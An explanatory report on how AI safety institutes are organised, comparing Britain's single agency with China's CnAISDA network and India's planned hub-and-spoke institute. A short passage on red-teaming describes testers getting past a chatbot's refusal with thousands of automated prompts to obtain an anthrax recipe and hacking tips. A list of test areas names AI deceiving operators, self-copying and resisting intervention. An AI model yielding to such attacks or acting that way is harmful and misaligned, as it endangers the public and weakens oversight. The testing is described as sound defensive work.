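# China's networked and India's hub-and-spoke AI safety institutes

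## What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies and tries to reduce risks from artificial intelligence, often by testing advanced models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a single agency with its own staff and budget. China and India instead spread the work across existing organisations, which makes it harder to tell what their institutes can do and who is responsible for them.

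AI safety institutes differ in the risks they focus on. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that some concentrate on present harms such as privacy violations, biased systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Others prioritize catastrophes, such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure or an advanced system that people can no longer control. Britain's official definition, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), covers both. It defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affect one person or the whole world.

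### Frontier models and how institutes test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes quickly, and in the autumn of 2026 it included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that people dispute the term, and it gave its institute a remit that also includes narrow systems (designed for one task) if their potential for harm is high.

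An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Testers build sets of tests, which the AI Security Institute calls evaluation suites, that they can run on successive powerful models to update their assessments as the models improve.

In one 2026 study, the AI Security Institute measured the cyber capabilities of leading closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Two recent open models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Governments can use this lag as a rough estimate of how long they have to prepare before a new hacking ability becomes available to everyone, because a developer can restrict or withdraw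 a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one after people have copied it.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report, describes a session in which four of the British institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly for the ingredients, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually it gave them a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team passes such findings to the developers, who try to repair the weakness and report back.

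The cyber study measured ability, whereas the anthrax session measured how well a model's safeguards stand up to somebody determined to get round them. A government needs both, since a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less of a danger than a weaker one with none. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned early evaluations in four areas:

- abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, in fields such as cyber-crime, biology and chemistry;
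- effects on society, including manipulation, bias and harm to privacy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators, self-copying or resisting human attempts to intervene.

The department admitted from the start that these tests have limits. Evaluators can underestimate a system, and their failure to draw out a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the ability is absent, because a more patient attacker might succeed. The department therefore decided that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". It hoped the tests would give early warning of the worst risks and help governments and companies make better-informed decisions.

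### Bletchley Park and the first two institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with initial funding of £100 million. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Singer and colleagues, Britain focused the summit on major risks from frontier AI, and its decision to invite China caused considerable controversy. The United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and twenty-five other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

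Britain and the United States used the summit to announce their institutes. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, promised that the two bodies would work "in lockstep" on safe and trustworthy AI. China had no such body to announce, but according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics to Bletchley, and China signed the declaration.

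The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave two reasons for a government to test AI systems even though developers employ their own safety researchers. First, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard for their quality and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, later made a similar point to the New York Times: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Second, testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon requires very sensitive knowledge, which a state can hardly hand to a private firm.

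The department gave the AI Safety Institute three core functions, the first of which was to "develop and conduct evaluations on advanced AI systems". The institute later specified that it would assess new models both before and after deployment. Testing before release matters most to the institute's purpose, because a developer can still change a model that the public does not yet have.

The second function was to "drive foundational AI safety research". The department reasoned that evaluations might be fundamentally limited as a way of assessing risk, and that governing AI well takes more than risk assessment. It therefore wanted better evaluation methods, new technical tools for regulators, and work on safer systems in areas that industry neglects.

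The last was to "facilitate information exchange". The department had in mind voluntary channels between the institute and foreign partners, domestic policymakers, companies, academics, civil society and the public. Competition law and worries about intellectual property restrict what rival developers can tell one another, so a state body that they all trust might act as an intermediary. The institute also became the secretariat for an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which governments had agreed to at the summit and which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

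### The British agency today

The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the institute's focus as narrowing, away from misinformation and effects on society and towards crime and national security. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible at the time, insisted that the work would stay the same. The institute's later research on persuasion and on keeping AI systems under control suggests that its scope narrowed less than the new name implied.

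It began in the science department but has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the move in July 2026, along with the transfer of responsibility for AI strategy. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, according to the signatures on de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

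The AI Security Institute reports on its website that it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100, so the institute has either grown or counts staff differently. It also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

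HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026 but gave no period for the sum, so a new annual budget cannot be calculated from it. Press reports give different totals for the institute's funding. The New York Times wrote of £360 million in government backing, while Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, mentions £240 million granted in 2025. The two figures may cover different years. Both articles put the budget of the American counterpart, which the US government has renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million a year. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, Britain's annual £66 million is nearly nine times as much.

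This is a single agency because the people, the money and the decisions are in one place. A developer that wants to submit a model for testing knows where to send it, and Parliament knows whom to question, though it does not always get a prompt answer. In a September 2026 letter to the institute, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date eventually offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The committee called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

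### A tester is not a regulator

Unlike a regulator, the British institute has no legal power to demand information from a company, order it to fix a fault or keep a product off the market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Its access to unreleased models depended on pledges that the leading companies had made to the prime minister.

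The arrangement has worked better than one might expect. The red team has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its leader, Xander Davies, says that developers strengthen their systems in response. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. No other government organisation outside the United States was given access.

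Five months later, Anthropic reportedly declined to submit a successor model to the institute for testing before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed the news from the Financial Times. Anthropic had given no public reason by the time ITPro published. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before. That was fair evidence of the institute's standing, but the institute still lacked access to Anthropic's model.

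By October the outlook had improved. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the arrangements as voluntary agreements with the major developers. It also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Britain is home to no major developer, and Narayan said of relying on other people's technology that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". So even an institute with ample money and respected staff can test a closed model before release only if its developer agrees, and perhaps only if the developer's own government does too. A statutory right of access would solve this problem for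 domestic companies but would help much less with foreign ones.

### The Chinese and Indian institutes

Singer and colleagues count ten jurisdictions that had launched institutes by the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, several of which cooperate through an international network. The newer institutes differed from Britain's in focus and structure. Attention to catastrophic risk had faded, and neither France nor India mentioned that advanced systems might be hard to control when announcing their institutes in January 2025. Canada, France and India also divided the work among existing organisations.

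The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris summit, brings existing universities, laboratories and state-linked research centres together under one name. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but in 2025 Singer and colleagues saw few signs that the association itself would test models rather than represent China in discussions abroad.

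The IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Under the plan, a government hub will select partner institutions and assign them work. In October 2026, an official still referred to the institute's formal establishment as a future step.

The British agency has staff, computers and a fragile but working arrangement for getting access to models. Can a body whose staff and equipment belong to its members or partners test AI models as well as the British agency does? Can it speak for its country abroad when foreign governments may be unsure whether they are dealing with the state or a group of academics? Who is accountable, and to whom, if it does its work badly or not at all?

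## How a network, a hub with spokes and a single agency differ

A single agency, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has its own staff and a head who directs them. A coordinating network is a set of independent organisations that act together under one name, with no central body commanding them. A hub-and-spoke design also relies on independent organisations, but a central body, the hub, selects them and assigns them work. On paper, CnAISDA is a coordinating network and the IndiaAI Safety Institute will be a hub with spokes, but real institutes often mix the designs.

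### Three ways to run a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) defines a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that work together towards a shared goal as well as their own. Members may join by choice or because a government orders or pays them to. A single agency is not a network because its departments are not autonomous. Provan and Kenis sort networks by who runs them.

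In the simplest form of network, the members run it themselves. They make decisions together on roughly equal terms, through regular meetings or informal contact, even if some are much larger or richer than others. They have no separate administrative body, and no single organisation represents the whole network.

One member may instead take charge while still doing some of the network's ordinary work. Provan and Kenis call this member the lead organisation. In a community policing network, it is likely to be the police department. All major decisions go through the lead organisation, and it may itself pay for the administration, collect contributions from the other members or control outside grants.

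Members or governments can also set up a separate body only to run the network. Provan and Kenis call this a network administrative organisation. It may be one person, or an office with a director, staff and a board drawn from the members. Unlike a lead organisation, it provides none of the network's services.

The members of a coordinating network, in the strict sense, run it together. In a hub-and-spoke institute, the hub is a lead organisation if it tests models alongside its partners, and a separate administrator if it only selects partners, hands out money and collects reports. An administrator hub has no testers of its own to fall back on when a partner fails to deliver. Many networks also have a secretariat, a small permanent staff that handles shared business such as arranging meetings. A secretariat that also takes decisions becomes an administrator in Provan and Kenis's sense.

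### Which form works when

Provan and Kenis argue that four conditions decide which form is likely to be effective:

| Condition | Members share control | One member leads | Separate administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread among members | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate; members monitor the administrator |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
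| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Trust must be widespread among members that share control, whereas under a lead organisation each member mostly needs a working relationship with the leader. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared control works best with fewer than six to eight organisations. They took this range from research on small groups and stressed that no number is right for every network. When more organisations share control, they tend either to neglect common problems or to spend a great deal of time on coordination.

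Members that agree on goals can usually settle disputes among themselves, and where agreement is weaker, a lead organisation can decide for them. Organisations can have the same purpose without agreeing on a common goal. They may compete, as two laboratories that depend on the same research grants easily could, and competitors are often reluctant to share information.

Network-level skills are those the group needs but its members may lack, such as monitoring quality, resolving conflicts and dealing with funders. An AI safety institute that tests models needs many of these skills because somebody has to negotiate access with developers, set common methods and present the findings to other governments. By Provan and Kenis's reasoning, organisations that only discuss their separate research under a common name could manage with shared control, but joint testing needs a strong central organisation.

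The evidence for the theory is thin. *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cite the original article and found only six that considered all four conditions. One of the six, set in a developing country, partly contradicted the predictions about trust and agreement under a lead organisation. Its author attributed this to the members' dependence on one another's resources. Few of the 184 studies came from Asia, and about 85 per cent were case studies.

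The review found that networks with a lead organisation or an administrator appear more often in connection with effectiveness than networks under shared control. This may mostly reflect what scholars choose to study. Among the studies of a single form, 50 dealt with administrators, 35 with lead organisations and only 12 with shared control, and roughly a quarter of each group looked at effectiveness. Van den Oord and colleagues concluded that all eight propositions in the original theory were "still to be verified". Kenis co-wrote both the original theory and the review, so this conclusion is unlikely to reflect hostility to the theory. The theory can help describe institutes and spot likely trouble, but it can't be used to predict which will succeed.

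### Six tests of an institute's design

An institute's name reveals little about its design, and its founding announcement may not reveal much more. Six questions about who holds which powers are a better guide. The answers below are for pure cases:

| Question | Coordinating network | Hub and spokes | Single agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members? | The existing members | The hub | Nobody; the agency hires staff |
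| Who assigns work? | Members volunteer or agree | The hub | The agency's managers |
| Who pays? | Mostly each member | The hub, for the work it assigns | The government, through one budget |
| Who publishes results? | Each member, or all by consent | The hub, or partners on its terms | The agency |
| Who speaks for the whole? | Nobody, unless the members appoint someone | The hub | The agency's head |
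| Who can remove a leader or member? | Members can expel a member but not dismiss its head | The hub can drop a partner; the government can replace the hub's head | The government can replace the head |

An institute can combine features of different designs. Its central office may represent the whole institute but have no money to commission work from members, so it can only ask them for help. Members may accept common funding but insist on publishing separately. Separate publication makes it harder to suppress an awkward finding about a domestic company, but it also allows two members to publish contradictory assessments of the same model.

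Provan and Kenis observe that outsiders will generally not accept an individual member as the voice of the whole network, unless that member is the lead organisation. Appointing a spokesperson solves this problem, but members who no longer deal with funders and officials directly may feel left out.

A coordinating network has the least power to remove people, since its members have little formal accountability for common goals and follow common rules voluntarily. A hub can write obligations into a contract. Even so, van den Oord and colleagues note that some researchers have found a tension between accountability and autonomy in networks: a coordinator must monitor its partners, but monitoring them too closely may drive them away or destroy the independence that made them useful.

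### Forty-five links or ten

If ten equal organisations must each be able to deal directly with all the others, they need 45 links. In general, a network of *n* members needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A hub with ten spokes needs only ten links, even though it involves eleven organisations.

The gap widens as the group grows. Twenty equal members have 190 links, whereas a hub with twenty spokes has 20. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the membership. This is slower than exponential growth, although Provan and Kenis write that the number of potential relationships increases "exponentially". It is still fast enough to explain their concern about size, since going from six members to eight raises the number of links from 15 to 28.

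The partners benefit most from a hub, because each maintains one link instead of nine. The hub maintains ten, only one more than each member of an equal network, but its links are more demanding because it has to negotiate terms, check work and pass information between partners that may no longer talk to one another. A hub reduces the number of links but not the hours needed to test a model. Ten equal members can also make coordination easier by meeting in one room or electing a small committee, although a committee already concentrates some of the control.

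A hub is also a single point of failure. If a hub with ten spokes disappears, all ten links are lost, whereas if one organisation leaves a network of ten equal members, 36 of the 45 links survive and the other nine members can still reach one another.

The same thing can happen without a formal closure if a government announces a hub but gives it no director, staff or budget. The partners can continue their own research and contact one another informally, but nobody is responsible for admitting new partners, assigning and paying for work, combining the results or replying to foreign institutes. In this respect such a hub is worse than no hub, because partners may wait for instructions, while equal members know that they must coordinate among themselves.

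Provan and Kenis expected growing networks to move from shared control towards a central body, and rarely back. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions did this, starting as an informal group, then coming under a lead organisation and later a separate administrator. But in another case that van den Oord and colleagues cite, a network moved from a lead organisation towards partly shared control while its members were rebuilding trust. A coordinating network may therefore develop a working centre over time, but this is not assured.

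### Two borderline cases: France and Canada

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, known as INESIA, on 31 January 2025. The government communiqué, reproduced in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, tasked it with bringing together existing bodies without creating a new legal structure. The four main bodies are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that specialises in digital regulation. LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) called it a federation with no legal status that would mainly issue advisory opinions.

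Two government offices steer what otherwise seems to be a coordinating network. They are the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which acts on behalf of the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise in the economy ministry. These coordinators add authority, at least over two of the four members, since ANSSI belongs to the General Secretariat and the Directorate General handles PEReN's administration and finances. They are probably not there to reduce communication, because four equal members have six links, while two coordinators that dealt with all four members and with each other would have nine.

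The members lead some of the work. Under the programme for 2026 and 2027 described in LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026), ANSSI directs a project on the security of AI products, and the Directorate General holds quarterly meetings to brief members on the European Union's AI law. INESIA is therefore closest to a hub-and-spoke design with two hubs, neither of which exists solely to run the institute. A Franco-German agreement of July 2026 on evaluating advanced models reflects the same arrangement. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) lists both steering offices as participants alongside INESIA.

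Canada's institute is easier to classify. It sits inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, where a dedicated office leads policy coordination and international engagement, according to the department's *Question Period Note* (2025). The department has a separate agreement with each main partner. A contribution agreement with CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists across institutions, covers projects that researchers propose, and a memorandum of understanding with the National Research Council covers projects that the government directs.

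CIFAR is a spoke that runs a smaller network of its own. The government gave it $27 million to steer the researchers' stream in collaboration with Canada's three national AI institutes. According to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), a council with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the three institutes guides this programme. The department has delegated part of the coordination to CIFAR but kept the government's own projects and foreign relations, so a foreign institute that wants to work with Canada has one office to contact.

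### The case for spreading the work, and the objections

One attraction of a distributed institute is speed. A government can announce it as soon as its members agree, because they already have staff, buildings and legal status. France launched INESIA ten days before the Paris summit officially opened, but its detailed programme did not follow until a year later, though its members had been working in the meantime. A single agency can be quick too, as Britain announced its institute about seven months after announcing a taskforce. Shared decisions also take time, and Provan and Kenis warn that members' early enthusiasm can give way to burnout, leaving a few of them to do most of the work.

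Distributed institutes also look cheap. Canada's government set aside an initial 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, an average of 10 million a year, while Britain's institute receives £66 million a year. But this comparison may leave out costs that members of a distributed institute pay from their own budgets. A member under financial pressure is also likely to protect its own programmes before the common one. According to Provan and Kenis, even a lead organisation may be reluctant to pay for skills that only the network needs. A low central budget can therefore mean that an institute uses existing resources well or that it does less.

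The best argument for a distributed institute is that the experts already work in other organisations. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, written before India announced its institute, Chaudhuri (2024) noted that the skills needed to test AI systems "are not necessarily available within the government". He imagined an Indian institute as a physical location together with "a series of connections" to existing groups. Such connections can bring experience that no new agency could match quickly. France's measurement laboratory, for example, reports more than 15 years of work on measuring AI and more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics (LNE, 2025).

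But those experts still work for their own employers, who set their priorities and may not release them when the institute needs them. Experience with robots or image recognition also may not help much in testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon. And if laboratories use different methods, their results may not be comparable. A hub can impose a common method through its contracts, but it then needs enough of its own experts to judge whether its partners have followed it.

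A distributed institute also has political advantages. Chaudhuri met officials and industry representatives who feared that a safety institute would become another regulatory bureaucracy, and a link between existing organisations seems less threatening. In China's case, Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spares the government from choosing among rival institutions and makes it easier to change course. But it may also leave nobody clearly in charge. This matters little while members mainly attend conferences and publish their own research, but much more when a developer offers a new model for a week of testing before release, because somebody must then decide which laboratory gets access and whose judgement counts if two laboratories disagree.

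## China's association: its members, founders and ties to the state

CnAISDA has eight known members: two universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks under the industry ministry. None is a commercial AI company. All eight answer to the state in some way, but the association's own place in the Chinese bureaucracy is unclear.

### The eight members

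The association's website went online shortly before the Paris summit. It was only in English and had many dead links. DigiChina found eight "institutes" listed there. The types in this table largely follow *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety.

| Member | What it is | Connection with AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University, Beijing | Employs several of the founders; provides the association's address |
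| Peking University | University, Beijing | Has a laboratory that studies how to keep AI aligned with human values |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Employs Zeng Yi, who studies AI ethics and safety |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Evaluates models and hosts a leading conference |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory and model developer | Evaluates models and publishes methods for managing severe risks |
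| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory led by Andrew Yao | Contributes to research on dangerous decisions by AI agents |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Evaluates models and helps to write standards |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Little known record |

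The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest example of a member that builds AI models. In July 2025 it presented SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model with extra safety training, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. The laboratory also tests other developers' models, so it might have to judge its competitors in a national testing scheme.

Companies take part in the association's work only by signing voluntary safety commitments. An industry alliance that works closely with CAICT launched the commitments in December 2024 with 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. CnAISDA's members issued an expanded version at the 2025 conference. In its announcement, republished by the Chinese security site Secrss, CAICT describes itself as a member of the network and the companies as signatories.

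Accounts of the second round differ. Concordia AI reported that five companies, including Honor and ZTE, had joined the original 17. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by the researchers who wrote the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, listed DeepSeek among the companies that were absent.

There is no public sign that the membership has changed since the launch. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), published in July by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, names the same eight institutions. However, it calls them initiators and puts the word "including" before the list, so other organisations may have joined without an announcement. The Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, which is not among the eight, co-hosted the event, but that does not prove it is a member.

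Some obvious candidates are missing from the association. The Cyberspace Administration of China wrote many of the country's AI rules but is not a member. It is also the internet censor, which would make it an awkward partner for foreign scientists. Peng Cheng Laboratory, whose director co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, is not a member either. In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest warned in *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* that the laboratory's close military links could complicate international work. Two municipal institutes, in Beijing and Shanghai, that had hoped to become the national body are also missing.

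### Why CCID?

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant. It does research for the government, supports industry bodies and does some work for the military industry. It had taken part in some unofficial international dialogues on the digital economy but had only a small role in discussions of AI policy abroad.

They offer two possible explanations for CCID's membership. One is that CCID provides administrative support. It describes itself as the lead coordinator of more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, so it has experience running groups whose members have their own interests. The other is that CCID represents industrial development in an association whose other members are mostly known for research or safety.

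Little public evidence supports the administrative explanation. The association's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua, and bodies at or close to Tsinghua organised the Paris launch and co-hosted the 2026 event. CCID has been more visible on the industrial side. Its head, Zhang Li, took part in the association's session at the 2025 World AI Conference, and a CCID representative helped present the company commitments there. This is consistent with CCID being there to represent industry, but it does not explain why the industry ministry needed a second member when CAICT already works with the same companies.

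### The people behind the association

Three of the four people most closely associated with CnAISDA's creation work at Tsinghua. One of them, Andrew Yao, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, its AI college and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. At the 2024 World AI Conference, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and asked whether people could live with it. Yao can voice such fears from an unusually secure position because Xi Jinping has publicly praised his scientific work.

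Xue Lan is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021, a science ministry advisory body he chaired published ethical norms for AI, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control. He also chaired the association's launch in Paris.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. She became the association's main public advocate, although Singer and colleagues did not find her name on its website in June 2025.

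Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation. He sits on a national committee that helps shape China's AI policy, served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and has briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, known as Beijing-AISI, one of the two municipal institutes the association left out.

All four had access to officials before the association existed, so Singer and colleagues expect it to gain most of its influence by raising the standing of its experts and members.

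### From a conference panel to Paris

Chinese scientists had discussed catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, but the first public sign of interest in a national institute came at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Max Tegmark, an American physicist and head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, joined Chinese and Western experts on a panel about AI safety. Several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month, and in July Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for China to set up an institute and join the international group.

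Also in July, the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, which set economic and social goals for the next five years. Their decision called for "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" and listed this alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. It did not mention a new institute or specify which AI risks the system should cover. An official explanation referred to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". But a later article by a provincial official in the party newspaper *People's Daily* called for research on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

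The decision made AI safety a more respectable cause, but it does not explain why China created CnAISDA in particular. A system of supervision suggests a body that can inspect models and enforce rules. According to AI Frontiers, many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test frontier models. The association was not equipped to test them when it launched.

Elmgren and Guest thought that two local institutes were meanwhile seeking promotion to the national level. A Shanghai group launched in July 2024 and Beijing-AISI followed in September, under the supervision of Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. Beijing-AISI adopted the same abbreviation as the foreign institutes, and the British one visited it in October. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute also appeared, including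 one that used the Chinese name the association later adopted but identified no people or organisations.

Zeng showed a slide in a speech at the United Nations that September that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The network's name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so somebody had thought of the name, and probably of a network, about five months before the launch. Zeng was promoting this national network in the same month his own Beijing institute opened. Still, Chinese and foreign policy experts in Beijing told DigiChina in late October and early November that China had not yet announced its counterpart.

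The delay may have had causes besides competition. Elmgren and Guest suggested that Chinese leaders might not want to follow a model set by Britain and the United States, or to create an institute for an international group that might then refuse to admit China. The group first met in San Francisco that November, and China was not among its ten initial members. By the following February, the distributed institutes of Canada, France and India had made a Chinese network look less unusual.

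Fu announced the association at a forum in Paris on 10 February 2025. Its official launch event, organised by the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua, took place the next day. Most of the preparation had happened in private, and it is not publicly known who made the final decision or when.

### Safety first in English, development first in Chinese

The association's Chinese name ends in "network" (*wangluo*) and puts development (*fazhan*) before safety (*anquan*). The official English name puts safety first and replaces "research network" with "association". The Chinese name implies only a connection between researchers, while the English name might lead readers to expect an organisation with officers and formal membership rules.

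Singer and colleagues suggest that the order was chosen for two audiences, so that foreign partners see an organisation devoted mainly to safety while Chinese readers see one that respects the government's emphasis on growth. They also suggest that the founders may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined.

The founders used the English name less consistently than this reading implies. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' account of the launch from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, puts development first in its headline and safety first in its closing paragraph. In the same week, Fu called the body a "network" in English. By July 2026, the Tsinghua institute was using "China AI Safety and Development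 Association" throughout its announcement. The final order may well be deliberate, but the early variations could also mean that several people were translating the name before anyone had settled it.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In international discussions of AI safety institutes it clearly means safety, but in Chinese politics it also appears in the terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina notes that balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's central messages, so it is conventional for the association's name to pair development with *anquan*. CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's international AI safety community took shape. Two members of the association may therefore both support AI *anquan* while one wants to prevent a system from escaping human control and the other wants to prevent cyberattacks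 or politically forbidden content.

### Legal form, sponsor, staff and budget

CnAISDA's legal form is not publicly known. In February 2025, DigiChina saw no clear indication that it was a government office. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a newsletter account by someone who attended events there, described it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, "not even a concrete organization". If this is right, the association may be unable to employ staff or sign contracts in its own name, and its members would have to do both for it.

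Evidence of government support has grown stronger since the launch. In February 2025, Fu and the organisers at Tsinghua both claimed government backing, but Concordia AI noted that no official had yet confirmed it in public. Huo Fupeng confirmed it in July, when he told the World AI Conference that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Huo directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The executive vice mayor of Shanghai spoke at the same session.

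A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had named the commission as a possible sponsor because it had begun to play a larger part in AI policy. Its March 2025 work report had also, for the first time, mentioned building safety into AI research. Huo's speech makes their guess more plausible, but he credited the government as a whole and did not say that the commission supervises or funds the association. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is another candidate, since the think tanks CAICT and CCID both belong to it. But a ministry's think tanks can join a network without the ministry taking responsibility for it. No public source identifies either the commission or the ministry as the official sponsor.

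In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at the association. AI Frontiers reported in October that it still had no staff or budget of its own, and no website in Chinese. No public evidence shows that this has since changed. The July 2026 announcement from Tsinghua describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and doesn't mention a head, legal form, staff or budget. But the announcement is a report on a workshop and might leave out such details, so the association could have acquired a small office without publicising it.

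The association's members probably pay for most of its work. They already employ the experts, and three Tsinghua centres and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted the 2026 workshop with the association. The association therefore depends heavily on Tsinghua, whose departments could shift their attention elsewhere.

### Did the government avoid picking a winner?

The "no winner" argument of Singer and colleagues is plausible because China had several serious candidates. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT all evaluate AI models, and each could have claimed the national role. Choosing one might have made the others less willing to cooperate with the government, and the choice would have been hard to reverse if that institution had performed badly. With a coalition, the government could raise the profile of them all and postpone the decision.

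The membership fits this argument quite well, since Beijing and Shanghai both have laboratories in the association and neither city's own AI safety institute became the national body. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025), the former minister gives a similar but more flattering reason, which is that many government departments, institutions and companies work on AI safety in China and a network allows them all to take part. Yet the membership is narrower than that, with no companies and neither municipal institute on the list.

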